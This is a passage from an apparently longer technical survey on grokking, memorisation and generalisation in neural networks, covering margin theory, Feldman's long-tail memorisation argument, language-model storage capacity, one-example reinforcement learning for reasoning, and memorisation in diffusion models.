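With α = 100 and L = 2, the first factor starts at 10,000, so a tiny change in direction is enough to fit the training data. The network then behaves like a linear model on its starting gradients, as in tangent kernel theory, and finds that model's widest-margin solution. When s reaches about (ln α)/λ, the first factor is no longer large. The weights then have to turn substantially to keep fitting the labels, and training moves towards a solution with the widest margin for the whole network. Lyu and colleagues prove that this switch is sharp, but they guarantee only that the later solution meets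 the first-order conditions for the widest margin. In regression, the network switches from the kernel's minimum-norm fit to one that meets the corresponding conditions for the smallest weights.

The switch therefore comes after about (ln α)/(ηλ) steps, so halving either the learning rate or the weight decay doubles that number. In one experiment, a two-layer ReLU network learned addition modulo 97 from 40% of the table, with η = 0.002 and λ = 0.0001. Its training accuracy reached 100% within a million steps, and its test accuracy jumped to 100% after about ten times as many. At these settings, weight decay alone takes 5 million steps to shrink the weights by a factor of 2.7. Larger starting weights or a smaller weight decay delayed the jump, as the theory predicts, but too much weight decay eventually made training accuracy collapse too.

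A simpler example shows why the later fit can be so much better. The model predicts (u₁² − v₁²)x₁ + (u₂² − v₂²)x₂ + …, with 100,000 features of which only three affect the label. The early fit has the widest margin when the length of the weights is measured in the ordinary way, and it needs on the order of 3 × 100,000 examples to predict well. The late fit has the widest margin when length is the sum of the absolute weights, which favours using few features, so it needs only on the order of 3² × ln(100,000), or about 100. With 256 examples, the model fitted the training set quickly, and much later its test accuracy jumped to 100%.

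The switch can also lower test accuracy. Lyu and colleagues built a data set with a wide ordinary margin, on which the early solution had 100% test accuracy. After much more training, test accuracy fell to nearly 50%, no better than guessing. They call this "misgrokking".

### Other accounts of grokking

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (*Omnigrok*, 2022) attribute grokking to the size of the weights. When they plotted loss against the length of the weight vector, the training loss was typically shaped like an L and the test loss like a U. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its training data quickly, but it predicts well on new data only after its weights have shrunk to the size where test loss is lowest. Using this idea, they produced grokking on images, text and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tables.

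Lyu and colleagues object that the size of the weights alone cannot explain the improvement. In the networks they study, rescaling all the weights leaves every classification unchanged, so large weights can represent any classifier that small weights can. They attribute the improvement to how the weights change direction as they shrink. The two accounts agree on the effects of the weights' starting size and of weight decay, and Lyu and colleagues add a mechanism for these effects.

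Neither account directly covers Power and colleagues' best-known run, which used no weight decay. When Lyu and colleagues trained without weight decay, their networks also eventually generalised perfectly, but the transition was no longer abrupt. They suggest that slow margin maximisation or falling sharpness could drive the later phase in such cases.

Grokking does not require a neural network. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression and Gaussian processes, and induced it on arithmetic data by adding irrelevant input dimensions. They think it may occur in any model fitted by trading off error against complexity. A late rise in test accuracy therefore does not require learning new features, though feature learning may still be the cause in networks trained on arithmetic tables.

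Researchers had still not settled on one explanation of grokking by 2026. *Deep Neural Networks Training Efficiency* (2026) cites 2025 studies that approach it through numerical stability and through quantum entanglement. Numerical stability matters because margin maximisation relies on ever smaller gradients. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, once the correct class's score leads by about 17, its probability rounds to exactly 1 and the loss to 0, and the part of the gradient that would raise the correct score further disappears. In the two-example model above, the first example would reach this lead when s is about 17 million, while the direction of the weights is still visibly short of its limit.

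## Rare examples that can only be learned by memorising them

In most of the cases so far, methods that left some label noise unfitted usually did as well as methods that fitted every label, or better. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that fitting every label can be the best strategy, because a learner that doesn't fit unusual examples also misses rare cases that would have helped it later.

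### A score for memorisation

Feldman's argument needs a definition of memorising a label. The memorisation score of a training example is

chance that the trained model labels it correctly − the same chance after training without it.

The chances are taken over random starting weights and random batches. A typical photograph of a cat scores near 0, because the network would learn to label it correctly from the other cats. A photograph of a cat labelled "truck" scores near 1 if the network fits it, because the network could not learn that label from the rest of the data.

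The expected memorisation score, averaged over the training set, equals the expected generalisation gap, apart from a difference of one example in training set size. For the small Inception network of Zhang and colleagues, the average score would be about 0.14 with true labels and 0.90 with random ones. A large gap therefore means that the network has memorised many labels, but it doesn't show whether memorising them helped it generalise.

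### What it costs to ignore single examples

Feldman assumes that each class consists of many subgroups, such as birds of one species photographed from one angle. The learner often cannot work out a subgroup's label from other subgroups, and it doesn't know how common each subgroup is. Image and text collections typically have a long tail, in which rare subgroups together make up a large share of the data.

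A subgroup with frequency α appears exactly once among n training examples with probability nα(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹. The average of α over all subgroups, weighted by this probability, is τ, the expected frequency of a subgroup that has appeared once. Feldman proves that, without label noise, each training example that is the only one from its subgroup adds τ to a model's expected error on new data if the model gets it wrong, for every learning method and every training set.

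For example, suppose a training set has 1,000 examples in two classes, and a coin toss decides each subgroup's label. Half the data comes from 500 uncommon subgroups, each with a frequency of 1 in 1,000. The other half comes from 500,000 very rare subgroups, each with a frequency of 1 in a million. On average, about 184 uncommon subgroups and 500 very rare ones appear exactly once in the training set.

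A model that fits every label has an error of about 34%, all from subgroups it has never seen. If it instead guesses on the 684 subgroups it has seen once, its error rises to about 43%. Almost all of the increase comes from the 184 uncommon subgroups. Fitting the 500 very rare ones lowers the error by only about 0.025 percentage points, because they will hardly ever come up again. But the model has only one example of each, so it cannot tell the uncommon subgroups from the very rare ones and must memorise all 684 labels to get the benefit of the 184.

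The argument requires many subgroups with a frequency near 1/n. If the 500 uncommon subgroups were instead 50 subgroups with a frequency of 1 in 100, nearly all of them would appear several times. Guessing on the single examples would then lower accuracy by less than 0.04 points.

Feldman also calculates the loss in accuracy for a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common subgroup has frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subgroup. With ten classes, a learner that does not fit these single examples loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy, when the best possible error is about 15%.

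A learner should usually fit single examples even if some of their labels are wrong, because the observed label is still the best guess. If annotators flip 10% of the labels in the two-class example, guessing on the single examples still lowers accuracy by about 7 points, compared with 9 when all the labels are correct. The theory doesn't justify fitting wrong labels in well-represented subgroups, where the learner can infer the correct label from the other examples and memorising the wrong one can do harm.

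Fitting an example helps only if it also changes the predictions for similar inputs. Narrow spikes like those of Haas and colleagues would not affect the rest of the subgroup. Feldman therefore assumes that a model's prediction on a single training example usually carries over to its subgroup. He shows this for nearest-neighbour rules on well-separated clusters, and for linear classifiers with a wide margin when different subgroups point in nearly perpendicular directions. Gamba and colleagues found wide regions of wrong predictions around mislabelled images, which suggests that large image classifiers also generalise from single examples.

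In this model, anything that limits memorisation raises the error, most of all for small groups. Differential privacy limits memorisation by guaranteeing that no single example can change the trained model much. Feldman cites an experiment in which private training reached 82.7% accuracy on photographs of house numbers, compared with 92.8% for the same model without privacy. A large learning rate would also raise the error if it kept a network from fitting isolated labels that were correct.

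### Memorised images in real data sets

Calculating the scores directly would take millions of training runs, because each example has to be left out in turn. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100 and 2,000 on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the training images. Each image was missing from about 30% of the runs, so they could estimate its score by comparing the networks trained on it with those trained without it.

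On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. The high-scoring images were a mix of unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled pictures. Removing the 32% lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6. This suggests that the memorised labels were not mostly noise, because removing noisy labels should do less harm than removing random ones. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of memorisation, because removing an image also removes anything general that the network could have learned from it.

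The long-tail theory also predicts that many memorised images should each help with a few similar test images. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class that met two conditions. The training image had to have a memorisation score of at least 0.25, and including it in training had to raise the chance of a correct answer on the test image by at least 15 percentage points. They found 35 pairs in MNIST, 1,015 in CIFAR-100 and 1,641 in ImageNet. The ImageNet pairs included 1,462 different test images, about 3% of the test set, and 1,298 of these were paired with only one training image.

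They then removed the paired training images from CIFAR-100, at most 2% of the training set, and retrained the network 100 times. Test accuracy fell by 2.54 points, from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 paired test images fell from 72% to 45%, which accounts for 2.38 of those points. The removed images had therefore improved accuracy almost entirely on the test images they resembled.

Some of the benefit of memorisation comes from how the data was collected. When a training image raised the chance of a correct answer on a test image by more than 0.4, the two were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. More than 80% of the pairs had a smaller effect, and most of those looked alike but came from different series. CIFAR-100 contains many near-duplicates, so results on it probably overstate how much memorisation would help with independently collected photographs.

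Feldman and Zhang also tried a quicker method, in which they trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, froze everything except its last layer, and retrained that layer on the random subsets. Only 38 images had a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The frozen layers already placed unusual images close to others of their class, so most of the memorising happens before the last layer.

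### The same problem in linear regression

Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi (2022), in *Memorize to Generalize*, proved a related result for linear regression with more features than examples, without relying on subgroups. In the simplest case, the features are uncorrelated and have variance 1, and the true weights are random with an expected squared length of 1.

Take one principal direction of the training data. In that direction, the signal contributes a variance s to the labels and the noise contributes σ². The learner sees only the sum, so its best strategy is to fit a share s/(s + σ²) of it. The remaining share is σ²/(s + σ²), which leaves a squared training error of

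(σ²/(s + σ²))² × (s + σ²) = σ⁴/(s + σ²).

If s is 0.5 and σ² is 0.01, the learner should fit 98% of the label, noise included, because fitting less would lose signal. Its training error is then about 0.0002, or 2% of the noise variance. If σ² is 1, the training error should be 0.67, so memorising the labels is no longer the best strategy.

Cheng and colleagues prove that, in linear regression with a small noise variance σ², any estimator whose training error is above a constant multiple of σ⁴ has a higher prediction error than the best estimator, by an amount at least proportional to its training error. This increase can be small. With twice as many features as examples and σ² = 0.01, the lowest possible excess error is about 0.51. By their formula, the best estimator with a training error of σ² is less than 0.002 worse. The minimum-norm exact fit is about 0.0004 worse than ridge regression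 with the best penalty.

Memorised features can also help with inputs unlike any training example. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) studies linear models in which each example contains a few features, some so rare that they appear only once in the training data. If a training example has the label 5 and its common features contribute 3, fitting the label exactly gives its rare feature a weight of 2. If another example gives a second rare feature a weight of 4, the model can predict that the two together contribute 6, even though they never appeared together in training. Fitting the labels exactly also puts any label noise into these weights, so if the noise has variance σ², a new input with t such features has an expected squared error of up to about σ²t.

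The idea has been tested with networks that add up the digits in three pictures. Some training inputs included handwritten characters from Omniglot, a collection of many alphabets, and each character class appeared only once. Networks that processed the three pictures separately gave correct sums for new inputs with two of these characters, provided they had memorised the training data. Predictions were much worse when strong weight decay prevented memorisation, or when a network processed all three pictures as a single image.

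### Exceptions that hide a false rule

Memorising exceptions can also keep a network from learning the rule that would explain them. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of telling cows from camels. In the training photographs, 90% of the cows stand on grass and 90% of the camels on sand. The background is easier to learn than the animal, so a network starts by classifying the photographs by their background.

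Suppose a network is trained to identify the animal in photographs, and the background indicates the right answer in 90% of them. If the photographs have no other details, the network must learn to recognise the animal to fit the remaining 10%. If each photograph also has details of its own, such as a particular pattern of pixels, the network can memorise the exceptions instead. The training loss then falls to almost nothing while the network still relies on the background. Bayat and colleagues prove this for a linear classifier with very weak weight decay. If the background feature is strong enough and there are enough individual details, then as the data set grows the classifier fits every training example but labels almost every new one by its background.

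They propose a remedy called memorisation-aware training, which raises an example's loss if networks that have not seen that example misclassify it. The table compares this method with ordinary training on four data sets that contain misleading cues. It gives test accuracy in per cent, both on average and for the group with the lowest accuracy, such as waterbirds photographed on land. For both methods, the experimenters used group labels only to choose the final model.

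| Data set | Ordinary: average | Ordinary: worst group | Memorisation-aware: average | Memorisation-aware: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (photographs) | 97.3 | 72.6 | 90.4 | 88.1 |
| CelebA (faces) | 95.6 | 47.2 | 92.4 | 90.5 |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 82.4 | 67.9 | 79.4 | 74.6 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 83.1 | 69.5 | 84.3 | 74.0 |

The method raised accuracy in the worst group on all four data sets but lowered average accuracy on three. On Waterbirds, it also lowered the memorisation scores and made them more similar across groups. Because the method also changes how much each example counts in training, the gains in accuracy may not come from reduced memorisation alone.

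Two later papers looked for where networks store memorised exceptions. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that a small share of units stores the minority examples, and that disabling them greatly lowers accuracy on the minority groups but hardly affects the majority. *FairDropout* (2025) identified the units that mattered most for fitting each minority training example. Switching them off improved test accuracy in the worst-performing group in about 75% of cases.

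Feldman and Bayat make different assumptions about the data. In the long-tail model, the learner can't reliably infer a rare subgroup's label from other subgroups, and new data has the same mix of subgroups as the training data. In the cow example, the animal's appearance explains every exception, and the link between animal and background disappears in new data. Whether memorising an exception helps therefore depends on whether the network could have learned a rule that covers it.

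### Less memorising with more data

The long-tail theory implies that memorising should matter less once most subgroups have several examples. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) proved a version of this in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*. They measured memorisation as the information a model stores about its training inputs beyond what describes the underlying cluster. The language models in the next section also store inputs, in the form of passages of text.

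In their simplest problem, the learner has n examples from a cluster in d dimensions and must distinguish the cluster's members from random points. Any method that does clearly better than guessing must store at least on the order of d/n bits of such information. With 10,000 dimensions and ignoring constants, that is 10,000 bits for one example and 100 bits for 100 examples. Simple methods come close to this minimum for up to about √d examples, so in that range a model can store less when it has more data.

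Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of memorisation by suppressing it during training (*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*). They gave every training image a second, random label and added a small output layer trained to predict it from the network's final features. On ImageNet, this layer learned about 70% of the random labels, although the rest of the network was trained only on the true labels. To suppress memorisation, they then penalised the network whenever the random labels were predictable.

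The penalty raised ImageNet test accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, to 68.5%, but lowered it on CIFAR-100, which has far fewer images per class. It also brought no improvement on small fractions of ImageNet, although networks memorise more on smaller data sets. On a version of ImageNet in which many classes have few images, the network trained with the penalty could no longer recognise those classes. The penalty helped substantially on ImageNet with added wrong labels. These results fit the long-tail theory, in which memorising helps with rare cases but not with wrong labels that contradict many other examples.

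The penalty did not remove memorisation altogether. It applied only to the last of 12 layers, and random labels became easier to predict from layers 2 to 6. When Becker and colleagues penalised all 12 layers, the random labels could not be predicted from any layer, but the penalty no longer improved test accuracy. They suggest that the early layers may need some details of individual images even when the network does not use them to memorise labels.

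## Language models and image generators

Most of the training sets in the earlier cases were small enough for a network to fit, but those of the largest language models are too large. During pretraining, these models learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. A model with 100% training accuracy would rank the actual next token first at every position in that text. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, cite a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 tokens per parameter.

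### One pass through the text

A model that reads each text only once has little opportunity to overfit. The weights do not yet depend on a new text, so the training loss during a single pass is also a test loss. *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes* (2024) explains that each training step therefore follows, on average, the gradient of the loss on new data. This no longer holds in a second pass, because the weights already depend on the texts.

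Even with more passes, a large model would lack the capacity to fit its training data exactly. Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can store by training it on random sequences, which contain nothing to generalise from. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possible ones, and so contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits of information. A model that gives a sequence probability p can encode it in −log₂ p bits, and the amount it has stored is 704 bits minus that length. The researchers added up these amounts over the training set, repeated this with larger sets, and took the highest total as the model's capacity.

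GPT-style transformers stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. The average was 3.51 bits with 16-bit parameters and 3.83 with 32-bit parameters, so doubling the precision added little. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 of the random sequences used in the experiment.

By this measure, the Llama model can store about 29 billion bits. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* that even unlimited computation would leave a loss of about 3.4 bits per token on educational web text. At that rate, 15 trillion tokens contain about 51 trillion unpredictable bits, about 1,800 times the model's capacity. They based the estimate on models with at most 344 million parameters, but the gap is too wide for this to matter.

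Other measurements of capacity are lower. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found about 2 bits per parameter when the model saw each fact 1,000 times, and 1 bit when it saw each fact 100 times. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports at least 2 bits per parameter for adapters, which are small sets of extra weights used to fine-tune a trained model. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), Song and Ye found 0.785 bits per parameter in small transformers trained on random labels.

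Song and Ye also show that whether a model memorises depends on how long memorising takes, as well as on the model's capacity. If random labels take up a fraction f of the capacity, the model needs about 12 × e^(11.1f) passes through the data to fit them, or 37 passes at f = 0.1 and about 3,100 at f = 0.5. On division tables like those in the grokking experiments, small models with enough capacity to memorise the training entries generalised without any delay, because they learned the rule faster than they could memorise the entries.

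### Test loss around the capacity limit

Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment on passages of web text with duplicates removed. Test loss rose as the training set approached the model's capacity and fell quickly once the set exceeded it. They suggest that a model without room to store each passage separately has to share information between passages, and so learns general patterns. They call this change grokking, although it happens as the data set grows, not as training continues.

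This is double descent with the amount of data on the horizontal axis. Large pretraining runs lie far beyond the peak, where the model has too much data to fit, which is consistent with the absence of a peak in scaling studies.

When the training set was large enough, the models completed training passages from their first 32 tokens about as often as they completed unseen passages. Morris and colleagues conclude that the successful completions came from generalisation. They also predict that, for models trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter, one cannot tell from the loss on an average passage whether that passage was in the training set.

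The prediction applies to average passages in a collection without duplicates. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that language models reproduce more training text word for word when the model is larger, the text is duplicated more often, or the prompt is longer. A model can therefore memorise some passages without coming close to fitting the whole collection exactly.

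### Repeated text and small fine-tuning sets

Developers who run short of good text let their models read it more than once. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared such runs with runs on fresh text. A token in the second pass was worth 87% to 102% of a fresh one. The extra loss compared with the same amount of fresh text was about

0.02 × z^1.07 bits per byte, where z = (passes − 1) × parameters / distinct tokens.

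For example, a model with 300 million parameters trained for four epochs on a billion tokens has z = 0.9 and an extra loss of about 0.018 bits per byte. With 100 billion distinct tokens, the extra loss would be less than a hundredth of that.

Larger models overfit after fewer passes over the same text. On a billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. Of the runs with repeated passes that Chai and Xiong could compare with a single pass over the same text, about a quarter ended with a higher loss. Extra parameters did not make a closer fit harmless in these experiments, unlike in the wide image classifiers trained to completion.

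Repeating only part of the training data also harms a model. Chudnovsky and colleagues kept 90% of the training tokens unique and filled the other 10% with repeated documents from a smaller pool. The loss on new text was highest at an intermediate number of repeats. For a model with 344 million parameters, it peaked at about 155 repeats of a pool of 4.5 million tokens, where the model was no better than one trained on unique text with two thirds of the computation.

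That pool contains roughly 15 million unpredictable bits, about 1% of what the model could store at 3.6 bits per parameter, so lack of space is unlikely to explain the damage. Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduced a similar peak in linear regression when some examples were duplicated and the model lacked some features. They attribute it to a trade-off between fitting the repeated examples and predicting the others.

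Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a much smaller dataset, often for several passes, and the model can memorise that data. In the *FictionalQA* (2025) experiments, models soon memorised a small set of invented documents word for word, even when ordinary web text was mixed in. The loss on held-out documents fell and then rose.

Test loss can rise without the answers getting worse. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that, with too much training, test perplexity (the exponential of the loss) rose while test accuracy stayed stable, as Soudry and colleagues had seen on CIFAR-10. Perplexity rose more steeply in larger models. The best learning rate was lower for larger models and for larger data sets.

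### Reinforcement learning on one problem

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Training makes the solutions that scored above the group's average more likely. The model fits the data exactly when every solution it samples ends in the correct answer, but the training data do not specify the reasoning that comes before that answer.

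Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on a single problem. Its score on the MATH500 test problems rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached when trained on 1,209 problems. Training on many other single problems, one at a time, also raised the score by 30 points or more.

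The main training problem in the analysis is to find the wind speed that exerts a given pressure on a sail. The model sampled 1,024 solutions per step, and its training accuracy came close to 100% before step 100. Its average score on six mathematics tests rose by another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. When the model trained on a geometry problem instead, the average rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. After about 1,400 steps on the sail problem, the model began to mix the correct calculation with unintelligible text in several languages, but its solutions to the test problems remained readable and accurate.

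The algorithm's formula makes continued learning surprising. Each solution's weight in the update is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If all the solutions in a group are correct, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, as *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) points out.

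If 99% of the solutions are correct, however, about 10 of the 128 groups of eight still contain a wrong one. That wrong solution gets a weight of about −2.5, and each correct solution in its group gets about 0.4. Wang and colleagues also gave the model a bonus for varied output, and without it the scores improved little after step 150. Weight decay made almost no difference, so they distinguish the effect from grokking.

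The official answer to the sail problem is 12.8, but the correct value is about 12.7. The table gives the model's best MATH500 score, in per cent, after training with different rewarded answers.

| Rewarded answer | Training accuracy levelled off | Best MATH500 score |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8 (official) | yes | 74.8 |
| 12.7 (more accurate) | yes | 73.4 |
| 4 (wrong, but the model sometimes gives it) | yes | 57.0 |
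| 929725 (wrong, and the model never finds it) | no | 64.4 |
| none, only the bonus for variety and the penalties | no | 65.4 |

Learning to give the answer 4 harmed the model more than earning no reward. Learning the slightly wrong answer 12.8 did almost no harm, probably because the model can reach it by reasoning correctly and rounding carelessly.

### Replications and objections

Part of the gain comes from better formatting, because before training the model often failed to end its solution with an answer in the required form. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that correcting this may account for most of the improvement from some problems, and that it accounts for a large part of the improvement from the full data set. Training on the sail problem brought clear gains beyond formatting.

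Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained several models on eight problems and found that most of the improvement came before the training reward levelled off. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 29.7 points on MATH500 by step 302, when its reward levelled off, and at most 1.5 points afterwards. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained 10.8 points before its reward levelled off at step 55, and did not improve after that. The Llama models often reached the right answer through steps that did not support it, which Rahman and colleagues interpret as memorising. A Llama model generalised much better if they first fine-tuned it on worked reasoning.

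The gains also depend on how similar the new tasks are to the training task. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that training on one logic puzzle improved a model on puzzles of the same kind but not on puzzles of other kinds. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) describes gains in other disciplines from training on a single problem, but tested only a few such problems.

The most serious objection is that the Qwen models' pretraining data may have included the test problems. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Training with random rewards raised the same model's MATH500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, but the gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer competition. Some researchers instead attribute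 the gains to a detail of the algorithm that strengthens the model's habit of reasoning in computer code, and others to the model's general strength. The dispute was still open in October 2026.

Wang and colleagues reported that training on one problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2025 from 6.7% to 10.8%. The competition has 30 problems, so the model gained little more than one correct answer. With so little evidence from new tests, it is hard to say how much of the effect comes from better reasoning.

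The improvement depends heavily on what the model could do before this training, whatever the cause of the improvement. As in the two-weight example of the first section, the starting weights determine which exact fit training finds, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters can fit one mathematics problem in far more ways than the two-weight model could fit its data.

Larger problem sets produce a more familiar pattern, in which training performance improves while test performance stays flat. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) describes a run on the whole MATH training set. After the fifth of 20 passes, the success rate on training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, while the score on MATH500 stayed at about 72%.

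### Why a perfect diffusion model only copies

Many image generators are diffusion models. Developers add random noise of varying strength to the training images and train a network to predict this noise, with squared error as the loss. To generate an image, a program starts from pure noise and uses the network to remove it step by step.

The loss cannot reach zero, because different combinations of image and noise can produce the same noisy picture. An exact fit therefore means the lowest possible loss, and mathematicians have a formula for the function that achieves it. Apart from a rescaling, the best guess at the clean image behind a noisy picture x is an average of all the training images, each with a weight proportional to

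exp(−(distance from x)² / 2Δ),

where Δ is the variance of the noise.

Suppose each image is a single number and the training set consists of −1 and 1. The best guess of the original image from a noisy value x is then tanh(x/Δ), where Δ is the variance of the noise. For x = 0.3, the guess is 0.29 when Δ is 1 and 0.995 when Δ is 0.1. As the noise shrinks, every sample moves to −1 or 1, so the model never generates 0.3, even if the real data include all the numbers between −1 and 1.

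In the earlier sections, many functions fit the training data exactly but differed between the training inputs, and a good training method could find one that predicted well there. In a diffusion model, the added noise spreads the training inputs over the whole space, so only one function achieves the lowest training loss. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, conclude that for these models memorising and generalising are incompatible and the theory of benign overfitting does not apply.

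### Two time scales

Diffusion models nevertheless generate new images, so their training must end with the loss well above its minimum. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025), Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues trained a network with 4 million parameters on 128 to 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. They counted a generated face as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

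The quality of the faces stopped improving after about 100,000 steps of SGD, whatever the size of the training set. The network began copying training images later, after roughly 300 steps for each image in the set, or about 300,000 steps for 1,024 images and 1.2 million for 4,096. Between the two times, it generated faces that were both good and new, and this period was longer for larger training sets.

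Each step used 512 images, so by the time copies appeared the network had seen each training image about 150,000 times, whatever the size of the set. Repetition alone could therefore have explained the result. To test this, Bonnaire and colleagues also trained with the full data set in every step, so that after a given number of steps every network had seen each of its images the same number of times. Copies still appeared later with larger sets, in proportion to the size of the set.

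Their explanation resembles the one for wide networks with squared loss, where gradient descent last fits the parts of the labels along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues. They analysed a network with a frozen random first layer, trained by gradient flow on Gaussian data. The eigenvalues that set the speed of learning fall into two groups. The large ones do not depend on the number of images and govern how the network learns the distribution of the data. The small ones govern memorisation, which takes time proportional to the number of images. Stopping training after the network has learned the distribution but before it memorises leaves out the part of the function specific to the training set.

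If the training set is large enough relative to the network's size, the network cannot represent the copying function, so it does not memorise however long it trains. In the simplified model, this happens when there are more training images than hidden units.

Bonnaire and colleagues' face-generating networks had between 1 and 16 million parameters, and the wider ones started producing good images and copying training images sooner. They trained with SGD, while most developers train diffusion models with Adam. On artificial data, Adam produced the same two time scales in far fewer steps.

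### Model size and learning rate

Marion and Wu tested these predictions on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images, using networks of 3 to 201 million parameters trained with Adam. Again, the time before memorising began grew in proportion to the number of images. Larger networks began to memorise sooner but also produced better images before that point, so the ratio of parameters to data cannot explain both effects.

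Higher learning rates and smaller batches both improved the best image quality. Marion, Wu and two co-authors had proved in 2025 that a large learning rate can prevent memorising, because the function that copies the training images usually lies at a sharp minimum, where gradient descent cannot settle. But the benefit in the new experiments came early in training, long before the network settled, and the stability limit does not cover that phase. Raising the learning rate also made memorising happen earlier, but less than proportionally. The highest rate in the new experiments was close to the one at which training diverges.

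Image quality got better, then worse, then better again, whether Marion and Wu compared the generated images with the training set or with held-back photographs. They could not explain this double descent, and it did not appear in similar experiments on ImageNet. Their quality measures also failed to distinguish copies from new images, because the training and held-back photographs come from the same distribution. *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026) offers another test, which measures how much a generated image reveals about which of several models produced it. Models that generalise have nearly identical outputs, so the image reveals little.

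Marion and Wu consider it largely settled that large diffusion models avoid memorising their training images because training on a big data set ends long before copying would begin. That explanation holds for the typical image, but Bonnaire and colleagues cite studies in which Stable Diffusion and DALL·E, two widely used image generators, reproduced some of their training images. Experiments on small, curated data sets cannot show how often this happens with images that appear many times in a web collection.

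Diffusion models for text behave in a similar way. In *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), a small model began to copy its training text at the point in training when its loss on held-out text suddenly rose. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports that such models overfit later when trained on more distinct text and earlier when they have more parameters. A model with one billion parameters, trained on the same billion tokens 480 times, still scored 56% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Scores on such tests usually began to fall long after the loss on held-out text had started to rise.
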